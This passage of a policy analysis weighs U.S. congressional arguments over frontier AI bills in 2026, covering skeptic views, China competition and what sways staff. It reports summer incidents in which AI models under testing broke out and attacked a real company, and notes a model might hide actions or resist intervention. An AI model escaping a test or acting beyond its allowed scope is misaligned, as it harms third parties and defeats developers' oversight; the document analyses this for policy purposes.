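| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | Approval before any release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

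All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws in place. The SAFE draft is the first bill to directly address AI that speeds up AI research. It would let the Commerce Department's testing center order developers to keep a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

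The concern has lasted three months, longer than most scares in Congress, but an election took place during that time. Democrats now expect to run the committees, which gives their staff a reason to draft bills regardless of what they think of Coxon. Republican support looks weaker. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, and Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the new version.

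### Whether the danger is speculative

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, made the skeptical case at the 2023 forum. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) objected mainly to the phrase "God-like AI", which an investor had made popular that spring. Omaar argued that such religious language makes scientists sound reckless and keeps people from weighing benefits against risks. Some people had similar fears about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which they thought might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and stopping the research would have been a mistake.

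Omaar still told the senators that policymakers have to prepare for the risk, because they can't know which experts are right about the future. Omaar proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would define artificial general intelligence, develop tests for it, and plan whom to notify if someone built it. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to the institute.

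The collider comparison is weaker than it looks. Physicists had good evidence that the machine was safe, because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. AI developers have no comparable evidence of safety. Unlike the people who built the collider, some AI developers also say their technology has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

ITIF's position had not changed much by 2026. Its founder, Robert Atkinson, told the April roundtable, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously because people need to know much more about how models work. An aide could accept both views and still support a testing bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a harder line in September, saying the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity were overstated.

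The summer break-ins weakened one part of the skeptical case. Brookings had argued in 2025 that AI systems do only what people tell them to, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research. The second claim is now out of date. The first is harder to judge, because the models in the break-ins were working on tasks that people had given them. Brookings had also warned that a badly specified task could go seriously wrong in a more capable system. The incidents fit that warning fairly well, but they came sooner than Brookings expected.

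The summer's incidents showed that a model can attack a real company that its developer meant to leave alone, and that leading developers don't always know how to keep a test contained. They don't establish that models have lasting goals of their own or would resist a determined effort to shut them down. They also give an aide very little evidence about whether the chance of extinction is 10% or one in a million.

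### Whether it distracts from present harms

Brookings argued that policymakers should spend most of their effort on AI's more urgent harms because researchers and officials have limited time and money, misalignment in today's systems is a real problem, and work on it may help with more distant dangers later. A busy legislative director will find this persuasive, since working on loss of control takes time away from other issues.

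Congress has shown little sign, though, of letting catastrophic risk crowd out ordinary harms, and if anything has done the opposite. The main AI measure that became law deals with sexual images. In September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, House leaders scheduled a bill on data centers and power but none on frontier AI.

Some provisions also serve both purposes. If the sponsor defined incidents broadly enough, an incident-reporting rule would cover a model that leaked medical records as well as one that broke out of a test. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities don't serve both purposes, so an aide who worries mainly about present harms has a fair reason to treat those limits differently. The break-ins do little to settle this dispute because it is about priorities.

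### Whether rules would help China

Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He later said the country couldn't have a moratorium because it would lose its edge. Regulation and a moratorium are different policies, and the strength of his argument depends on which one a bill resembles.

Johnson's warning is much stronger against mandatory pauses than against audits. If a law required a month of testing before each release, American developers with an eight-month lead who kept working on the next model during testing would release every model a month late, and their lead in released models would settle at seven months. If the law instead made them stop for a month before starting each new model, and they built three a year, they would lose three months of their lead every year and all of it in under three years. Both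 cases assume that Chinese developers neither slow down nor copy American work.

Some national security specialists make the opposite argument. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the April roundtable that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on security concerns. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people had smuggled the company's advanced chips to China, according to the Associated Press. A member who cares most about the U.S. lead could do more to protect it by stopping the smuggling than by opposing a yearly audit.

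Safety groups reply that being first doesn't protect a country from a system that its own developer can't control. The break-ins partly support this, since they happened at American companies that were trying to run safe tests. But they don't show how much capability the United States would give up by slowing down, or how China would respond.

### What might change an aide's mind

Concrete incidents are the best-supported influence on staff views. The Kill Switch Act followed one directly, and the break-ins were still shaping committee work and press coverage months later. Solender observes that bipartisan cooperation tends to revive after crises, citing the 2021 infrastructure law and the 2022 gun safety law. Ed Mills of Raymond James told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support for AI rules to overcome the president's opposition.

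Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the attacks had removed lingering doubts, but they had introduced their bill almost a year earlier, so they were trying to persuade others. Incidents may mostly give sponsors a better argument and a better time to make it, without changing many staff members' minds.

Warnings from insiders can influence an office quickly. LaCasse notes that Coxon's helped drive the Senate talks. Coxon gave up his equity, which made it harder to dismiss him as promoting a product. Hubinger still worked for a company that was weeks from selling shares to the public, and some people took the post for marketing. The employees' letter had a thousand times as many names but much less visible effect, so the number of insiders evidently matters less than what they give up and how many people hear about it.

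Coxon's influence is hard to separate from that of the break-ins because Anthropic was still disclosing incidents the day after he quit. A researcher could compare the number of members who cosponsored the Kill Switch Act from July 23 to September 7 with the number who did so in the following weeks, but the August recess would distort the comparison.

The evidence that trusted colleagues influence staff is mostly indirect. ControlAI found in Britain that supporters introduced it to other legislators, and Sanders seems to have counted on something similar when he invited senators himself. In the House, Garbarino had been talking with Obernolte about his own private meetings with AI executives, according to Axios. A Republican aide will probably listen more readily to either member's staff than to an advocate. Nobody has recorded those conversations, so colleagues could have a large influence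 that the evidence doesn't show.

Most policymakers and senior staff use AI every day, which could make them more or less concerned about frontier risk. An aide who sees a chatbot cite a bill that doesn't exist may find it hard to believe in superintelligence, while one who gets a week's research done in an hour may find it easier. Both are judging from office work, which is a poor test of what AI can do in hacking or biology. The April demonstration was a better test because people could type in their own questions. No survey seems to have compared heavy and light users' views of catastrophic risk.

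Party cues explain much of what members say, and those cues have changed direction more than once. The administration had dropped earlier safety-testing requirements. It later opposed Anthropic's plan to give its Mythos model to about 120 companies instead of 50, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In September, President Trump called the danger a hoax in a post. Hashim and colleagues reported that by December the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. A Republican aide who advised against an audit bill in September because of the president's post could now cite his task force to support one.

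Not everyone follows cues. Luna wanted a special session while Johnson was warning against one. Cues may also affect what aides write in memos more than what they believe. A sudden rise in Republican support for audits in 2027 could mean that staff had changed their minds, or only that they felt free to say what they already thought.

### Vivid events and missing precedents

Aides can read too much into a single event. The kidnapping answer impressed Garbarino because it arrived in under three seconds, but to judge uplift, an aide would need to know whether it was better than what a kidnapper could have found in an afternoon online. With the break-ins, an aide would want to know what the testers had told the model to do, whether it had evidence that the target was real, whether it hid anything, and whether it stopped when someone intervened. Anthropic's account covers some of this, and committee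 staff can ask for the records behind it.

A dramatic model can also look like the peak of AI capability. In GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation*, an analyst said Mythos was not the peak and predicted that models would become twice as powerful every four months. No one can check that forecast, because "twice as powerful" has no agreed meaning. The point that Mythos is not the peak is still a good reason not to write a law around one famous model.

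The opposite mistake is to reason that AI has never caused a catastrophe and therefore won't. A short clean record rules out less than people expect. If each of n models carried the same independent chance p of disaster, and none had occurred, the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten generations of frontier models, that upper limit is about 26%, though the true figure could easily be close to zero. An aide can't determine from the clean record where in that range the true figure lies, and the record is even weaker evidence about the next model if that model can do things the first ten couldn't.
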